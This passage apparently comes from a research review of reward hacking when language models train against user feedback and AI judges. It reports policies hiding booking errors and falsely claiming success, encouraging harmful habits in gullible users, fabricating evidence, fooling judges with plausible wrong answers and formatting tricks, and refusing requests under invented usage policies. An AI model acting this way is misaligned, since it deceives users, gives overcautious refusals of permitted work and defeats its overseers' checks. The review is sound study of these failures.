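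Of the four settings, booking-assistance bears most directly on correctness, because the tool's output shows whether a booking went through. When the tool returned an error, the policy stopped mentioning it. Sometimes it said that the booking had succeeded, sometimes it acted as if it had never called the tool, and sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip. The policy did not need to become more convincing for this to work, because a user who cannot see the error has no way to catch even a clumsy false report. This kind of training can therefore reduce accuracy even if the evaluator's false positive rate stays the same. The other three settings have no answer key, and they measure agreement and harm.

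The researchers concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. Real booking tools do not fail every time, and real people do not reliably enjoy the harmful things they try. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

Assuming that every user rewards bad advice is also unrealistic, so in a further test in therapy-talk, only some users were "gameable", meaning the policy could win their approval by harmful means. Short profiles described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

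The policy also learned which users to exploit without the word "gullible". In one version, half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The policy learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the gullible profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted extra care. In another version, gameable and other users opened with identical messages, so the policy had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

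### Filtering and safety data

Williams and colleagues tested whether filtering the training data would prevent this. Before each update, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and rejected harmful ones. They tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

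The filter, itself a second evaluator, failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that passed. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognize this as a problem.

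Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the training examples. It improved the policy's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but the policy still behaved harmfully in therapy-talk. Those tests had already missed most of the damage. The policy trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model, since hardly anything in a general test resembles the users it had learned to exploit.

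### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which differed only in how much weight this prediction had in training. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments.

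In a live A/B test, which assigns users to different versions at random, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher weight raised it by 28%. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so if the comparison group was typical, the 28% increase means roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. The replies became more cheerful, and strong optimization led to reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so a warm farewell is an easy way to get one, and the model ended conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

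Helpfulness and safety scores both fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. This is the clearest evidence here that user and annotator feedback can train a policy toward different behavior. For instance, the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. But the helpfulness score is a prediction of what annotators prefer, and the experiment had no answer key, so the lower score may or may not mean that more answers were wrong.

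Optimizing for user reactions can also fail to improve those reactions. *CharacterFlywheel (2026)* describes 15 successive versions of Meta's models for chatting with invented characters, which the developers optimized for engagement. For the twelfth version, a reward model rated the new replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet among users who engaged with the characters, engagement was 2.9% lower than with the previous version. The developers concluded that they had overfitted the reward model, and they now treat a rate above 65% on this comparison as a warning.

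### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

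OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

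Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well.

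By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

The A/B test could not have been an independent check on this reward. It measured whether users liked the model, partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new reward came from the same kind of click. If people approve of flattery, flattery raises both the reward and the test result. The first notice also included a promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may discourage flattery that users tire of, but users can be satisfied with a model that misinforms them.

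The episode is weaker evidence about training than the Meta experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that isolate the effect of the thumbs data. It also did not report whether the update gave more wrong answers to factual questions. OpenAI described the failure as excessive agreement. That can include endorsing false beliefs, as the earlier research on sycophancy found, but OpenAI did not say in its posts how often this happened.

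### Selecting replies that change people's minds

Research on political persuasion provides more evidence from real people, as well as a count of false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

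The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate.

To make the models more persuasive, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the participant. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This is best-of-N selection against a reward model, and it did not change the persuading model's weights. A separate method, supervised fine-tuning, changed the weights by training the model to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations.

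Some of the largest effects in the study had sources other than these two methods. One came from a prompt that told the model to persuade with facts and evidence. Another was the difference between the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently, independently of the study.

| What changed | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
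|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (Llama 3.1 models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1 models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 on average | −10 to −16 for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| Newer release of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Only the top row shows the effect of successfully optimizing replies against an evaluator, and the loss of accuracy there was small but real. Selecting replies with the reward model had less effect on models that had already been through their developers' full training, adding only 0.63 points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. The steep drops in accuracy came from the prompt, which involved no optimization, and from the newer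 GPT-4o, whose training nobody outside OpenAI can inspect.

The persuasive conditions all increased the number of claims the models made. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, and the prompt raised the newer GPT-4o's count above 25, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. In the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. This is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

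The false claims may not be what persuaded people. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others. Telling one model to use fabricated information also did not make it significantly more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If the finding is right, the audience is responding to the amount of apparent evidence, which is a different problem from an evaluator preferring wrong answers, and nothing in the reward stops the model from supplying false claims as evidence.

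The study also found that giving the models personal information about participants increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, which tempers the worry about models that have information about their users. In the simulated therapy sessions, targeting worked because users rewarded opposite kinds of advice, and people's responses to political arguments may not differ as sharply.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found no benefit from preference training. In it, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on attitudes from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale. Preference training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments then raised the effect only to 0.185, a difference well within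 chance. In the British experiments, by contrast, imitation added nothing and the reward model helped.

Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have had little left to learn from the preference pairs, because they came from the same data as the fine-tuning. The study had about 175 people in each group, so it could also have missed a further gain about three-quarters as large as the gain from fine-tuning. It did not measure factual accuracy.

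### Simulated audiences and invented evidence

Other researchers have trained models directly on the reactions of simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with about 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then fine-tuned the models on the winning versions. In a variant, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

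The paper's headline figures are large relative increases from low starting rates. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's sales pitches, or about three more pitches across the 1,024 products tested. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The abstract also pairs some results from different models, such as Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation.

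El and Zou found that misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure they counted. More misconduct did not always come with better results. One version of Qwen misrepresented products more often, with the rate rising from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its sales pitches did no better than before training. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This shows that the gain in appeal carries over to humans, but not that buyers believed the false details.

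*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result, using records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The language model being trained plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence, so a judge can check its claims against the list. Another language model plays a juror and outputs its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

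After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, a policy with 4 billion parameters moved a sceptical juror who started at 10% up by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 49 before training. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, the average rise went from 37 to 86 points. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The policies also invented more claims when they tried to persuade a home buyer or a patient seeking nutrition advice, although they had not been trained on those tasks.

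When Wei and colleagues showed a fixed version of the policy a sample of invented claims, it recognized those from late in training more easily than those from the start, so the inventions had not become subtler. Meanwhile, the policy itself became worse at telling invented claims from real evidence. So not all of the fabrication was deliberate deception, since the policy apparently could not always tell that a claim was false. After extra training to recognize fabrications, the policies identified them almost perfectly but used misleading or coercive tactics about as often as before, because the reward still favoured whatever persuaded the juror.

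Of the 42 tactics the researchers tracked, false information and misrepresentation were among the most strongly associated with a juror being persuaded, as were some honest tactics such as logical argument. The British experiments found no such advantage for false claims. The juror was a language model and the association is only a correlation, so it is weak evidence that fabrication would work as well on people.

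Penalizing the bad tactics helped more. Each type of misconduct that a judge model detected lowered the policy's reward by 0.3, so three types would cancel the largest possible gain from the sceptical juror. After 200 steps, misconduct had fallen by more than half for both policies, but the rise in the juror's belief was only 26–27% larger, a much smaller improvement than without the penalty. Combining the penalty with fine-tuning on honest examples from a stronger model gave a better trade-off between persuasion and misconduct. Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of fact, which suggests that false claims are harder to remove.

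The size of these reductions is uncertain because Wei and colleagues used the same judge model to assign the penalties and to count the misconduct. If the policy learned to mislead in ways that the judge doesn't detect, the count would fall without the policy becoming more honest.

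## Training against language-model judges that lack the answer

Answers in school mathematics are easier to check independently than the misconduct in the courtroom experiment, because each question has one correct number. An experimenter can hide that number from the judge and later compare it with the policy's answer. In experiments of this kind in 2026, judges approved more and more answers while the policies became little or no better at mathematics, and sometimes much worse.

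### A model that marks its own work

Zhou had the same model write answers and grade them. The main runs used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. Zhou then prompted it to act as a strict grader and gave it the question, the final answer and the working, but not the correct answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

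Zhou compared the model's final answers with the answer key on 1,319 test questions kept out of training to measure accuracy. After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, up from 71.6%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, the judge kept accepting about 90% of the answers and accuracy remained flat.

The original, untrained model also accepted far more of the new wrong answers, so the answers themselves had changed. The effect therefore can't be explained by leniency alone, even though the model was training on its own verdicts and might have become a more lenient judge. DPO itself was not the cause, since the control run that rewarded agreement with the answer key produced no such inflation.

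The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. This differs from flattering the judge, which seems to have a modest effect by itself. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took wrong solutions, added phrases such as compliments and appeals to authority, and showed them to 14 language-model judges. The phrases raised average scores by up to 8%.

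Zhou deliberately lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 20% by switching off its reasoning mode and requiring a brief reply in a fixed format. When the same model could reason at length, it answered 84% of a related set of questions correctly before training. After training, approval exceeded accuracy by only 8.6 points, compared with 73.5 in the main runs. Zhou argues that suppressing reasoning makes a task hard for the model without changing the task. That is a reasonable way to study hard tasks, but the 73.5-point gap is weak evidence about ordinary training on questions this easy.

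### How large the gap can get

Zhou's upper limit on the gap follows directly from the approval identity. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

approval − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true positive rate).

The first term on the right is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. The false positive rate cannot exceed 1, and rejecting correct answers only shrinks the gap, so the gap is at most 1 − accuracy.

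No experiment could violate this bound, though Zhou calls it falsifiable, because it only restates that approval cannot exceed 100%. The real finding is how close training brought the gap between approval and accuracy to its maximum. The gap reached 73.5 points out of a possible 79.1 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and 62 out of 68 for an 8-billion-parameter version. With reasoning switched on, the smaller policy's gap reached about half of its 16.4-point maximum. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the policy was already right 89% of the time, approval stayed slightly below accuracy.

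Training did not always open a gap between approval and accuracy, even where one was possible. Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. In three, approval rose from 65% to between 81% and 86%, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, neither approval nor the false positive rate rose. Chance therefore partly determined whether this policy found answers that fooled its judge.

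### Other judges and panels of judges

A different judge might catch errors that a model has learned to hide from itself. Zhou had models that the Qwen3-4B policy was not trained against mark its answers from before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
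| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, but it was barely stricter than Llama alone. In the run reported here, which had the mildest result, it accepted 55% of the wrong answers. It would have accepted 47% if its members had made their mistakes independently. The average over three runs was 65% after training.

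Zhou argues that voting does not help. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, then so is a panel of those judges, whether it decides by majority or unanimous vote. Training that makes wrong answers look more plausible therefore helps them pass any such panel. The argument depends on the judges responding to the same signs of plausibility, and the excess of unanimous mistakes suggests that these three did to some extent.

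Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73% on a sample of 128 questions. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy did not change.

Judges share many errors even when nobody has trained a policy against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries as much information as

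*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and a panel of any size with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel.

Kohli also tried standard methods of weighting the votes, but they closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

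### Picking the judge's favourite program

Zhou also found a large gap between approval and accuracy without training a policy, and with reasoning switched on. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and judged its own programs. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct. With a single program per problem, approval exceeded accuracy by 20 points. When the judge selected the program it rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points.

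The judge approved about 88% of the programs it rated highest, but only 29% of those passed the tests, compared with 27% of programs picked at random. Selection can raise accuracy only on problems where some of the 16 programs are right and others wrong, so the policy's limits may partly explain why the gain was so small.

Judging the same programs with Qwen3-8B reduced the gap to 37.8 points. The wording of the prompt mattered even more for some judges. A Llama judge's approval rate was 10.6 points below accuracy with a strict prompt and 72.2 points above it with a more lenient one.

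### Making the judge answer first

Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. A stricter procedure required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and passed the policy's answer only if the two matched. This reduced the false positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

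With this rule, a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has reached the same wrong answer itself. If it works independently, its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate could be at most about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions often end in different numbers.

In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Zhou also used this version as the training reward, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. However, the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed flat.

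There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the improvement. First, the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved only 20%. A developer who needs help supervising a capable model is unlikely to have a judge with that advantage. Second, the judge may have benefited from more thinking. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved the problem first could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens, while judges that scored a shown answer could write at most 256.

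Answering first can do harm when the judge can't solve the task. On the programming problems, it reduced Qwen3-8B's gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points but increased Qwen3-1.7B's from 58.8 to 63.7, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that a simple rule can match, such as numbers. Two good essays or plans will rarely be the same, and Zhou leaves such open-ended outputs to future work.

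In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the remedy with much stronger models on small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the best two from each round seeded the next. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged it with a widely used scoring template. Gozel counted how many of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

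One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The search settled on programs that also merged intervals with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. With the ordinary judge, 90 programs in one run and 93 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. When explaining a perfect score, the judge quoted the faulty line and called it correct. When the judge had to solve the task first, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs.

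On a second task, reading durations written as text, having the judge answer first made the results worse. The count rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75 because the judge's own solution accepted malformed input. In one of these runs, the programs ended with the same hidden-test score as the judge's solution.

Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, recommends asking a judge to solve a sample of tasks before relying on it. This check is sensible and inexpensive, but there is little evidence that it predicts success. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so it might easily have committed to a wrong solution in the runs where the remedy worked. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the task every time, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only four of 96 programs. So a developer can't assume that the larger model is the safer judge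 for a given task.

Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from eight popular frameworks and found none that used this remedy. Nine included an instruction for the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view, similar to the instruction that had failed in Zhou's test.

### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Zhou's policies usually judged themselves. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate models as policy and judge, and varied both. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges were Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The experiment covered 12 policy–judge pairs, with two to four training runs each. The policies wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K problems. The judges answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning, and their weights stayed fixed.

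Wang trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On 200 held-out problems, no pair's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points at any stage, which is about one standard error. Approval rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Here are the average results after 150 training steps for some of the pairs, along with controls that used the true labels as the reward, with two runs for each policy:

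| Policy | Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | True labels | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
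| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5B | True labels | – | 61% → 65% |

Even the strongest claim holds for the weakest judges, because the policies trained against them lost the ability to give right answers they had given before. The composition effect does not explain why the judges grew more lenient. Wang looked separately at 324 problems that both policies had always failed before training, and the judges' false positive rates rose about as much on these as on the rest.

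Training on true labels clearly helped only the larger policy. On a bigger test of 500 problems, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance (−1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of improvement under a good judge may come from the short training recipe rather than the judge. The recipe alone does not explain the collapses under weak judges, since training on true labels caused nothing similar.

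During training, a policy chooses its words partly at random, and the accuracy of these random samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. An experiment that measured only these samples might have reported that training on a judge's verdicts improved accuracy. Wang measured final accuracy by always taking the most likely next word. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's random samples were 23 points more accurate, but its most likely answers had improved by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The samples had mostly become more like the answer the policy was already most likely to give. A user who receives random samples would still benefit, but training on true labels produced the same early rise.

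The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. Of 220 such answers that Wang classified, 127 first went wrong in setting up the problem, 54 in arithmetic and 28 in reading the question. A few others were actually right, but the program that extracted final answers had misread them. These extraction errors were most common under the 7-billion-parameter judge, so the raw numbers somewhat overstate how often it accepted wrong answers.

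### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

A developer choosing a judge has some reason to suspect that the judge's skill relative to the policy matters more than its absolute skill. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that their single-policy baseline kept gaining reward after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. They argue that this problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy.

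Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The capability gap was the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. If this gap determines how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge, a judge with a larger gap should take longer to fool.

Two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance showed the opposite. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy (2.40) than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy (1.49), but the smaller judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner and more completely.

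Across all 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply late in training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the capability gap and how deeply judges were fooled was −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). The data can't formally separate the two explanations, because the interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, though the stronger correlation for AUC looks like evidence for the judge's own skill. Neither AUC nor the capability gap was clearly correlated with how soon a judge was fooled.

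More runs of the same kind would not help much, because the capability gap and the judge's skill are too closely related. The gap is calculated from the judge's AUC, and with only two policies, it differs from the judge's skill by one of two constants. The pairs also share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate. Wang tested only one judge smaller than its policy, and that judge solved about as many problems as the policy did (58.5% compared with 61%). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they supervise.

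Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less, but judges of similar size differed widely between families. Wang measured how far training raised each judge's false positive rate, as a share of the largest possible rise. For judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

### Which flaws training finds first

A judge may have many flaws that a particular policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Some still accepted a single "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare assertion that the answer was correct.

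A policy can learn such a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced each pattern just before reinforcement learning began and how often the judge accepted it, and called the product of the two rates the pattern's *exposure*. In one setup, the policy wrote "{" in 2.5% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. The policy wrote "Thought process:" in 0.7% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 86% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, the policy would be rewarded about 4.3 times per step for "{" and about 1.5 times for "Thought process:". It exploited "{" first in both runs.

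In the main experiment, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one with the highest false positive rate in only six. Exposure was less useful for predicting what happened later. In some runs, the policy replaced its original pattern with one that the judge accepted more often.

All of this exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, so it reinforces an accepted trick more strongly when the judge rejects most of the other answers. Lyu and colleagues calculated that this reinforcement was about 2.6 times as strong on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

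Before measuring exposure, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns, because they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 natural answers. In control runs without this fine-tuning, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which available trick a 1.5-billion-parameter policy will adopt, but it doesn't measure how often such tricks arise without fine-tuning.

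A weak policy constantly produces fluent wrong answers without any such preparation. Zhou had proposed a similar product as a warning sign, multiplying the policy's error rate by the judge's initial false positive rate. In eight of Wang's pairs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how badly the judge was eventually fooled, compared with 0.76 for the judge's AUC.

### Steering away from fragile rewards

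Developers often try to limit reward hacking by penalizing the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose instead penalizing the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change to an answer would lose most of the score. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the reward to be more accurate.

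A test of gradient regularization on GSM8K used a language-model judge and a Qwen2.5 policy, each with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy started at 37.5% accuracy. Training against the judge without any penalty reduced accuracy to 1.9%, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 55.5% and training with gradient regularization raised it to 67.8%. Replacing the judge with a rule that checked the final answer exactly, while keeping gradient regularization, raised it to 75.7%. Gradient regularization therefore recovered much of the accuracy lost to the judge's flaws, but not all of it.

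This judge also had the correct answer, and without a penalty, the policy fooled it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Such tricks may well be fragile, but a fluent solution with one wrong sum could be less so, because a judge that lacks the answer might accept many slightly different versions of it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong, though they did not see this happen.

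### Larger judges and open-ended tasks

The training experiments so far trained policies of at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests with no answer key. They treated the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained policies against those judges.

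Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning followed the familiar pattern, in which reward rose while the score from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, eventually fell. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse requests. It would write that a request broke a usage policy, which it made up to fit the request, and then add an assessment praising its own refusal.

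The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used as a judge in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's outputs over those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to their judges' prompt against outputs designed to win high scores, and found that a KL penalty did not improve the results.

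## Training solvers to pass or to fool a checker

Most of the judges in those experiments stayed fixed while a policy learned which errors they missed. A developer who has the correct answers can instead retrain the judge on the wrong answers that fooled it, then train the policy again. A *prover-verifier game* repeats this cycle. The policy is the *prover*, which writes solutions, and the judge is the *verifier*, usually a much smaller model.

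In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a game with grade-school mathematics. They wanted *legible* solutions, which a reader can follow well enough to notice any error. To make the verifier harder to fool, they also rewarded the prover for writing wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

### Completeness and soundness

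The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker but trustworthy verifier that the answer to a question is "yes". The verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it when the answer is "yes", and *sound* if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no".

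Kirchner and colleagues adapted both properties to written solutions. Completeness requires the helpful prover to always be right and the verifier to accept all its solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any prover from the same model family could write. Soundness is much stricter than a low false positive rate in a test, because it covers errors that nobody has yet trained a model to make. No real model or person meets either standard, so the researchers looked for high accuracy and resistance to a limited set of attacks.

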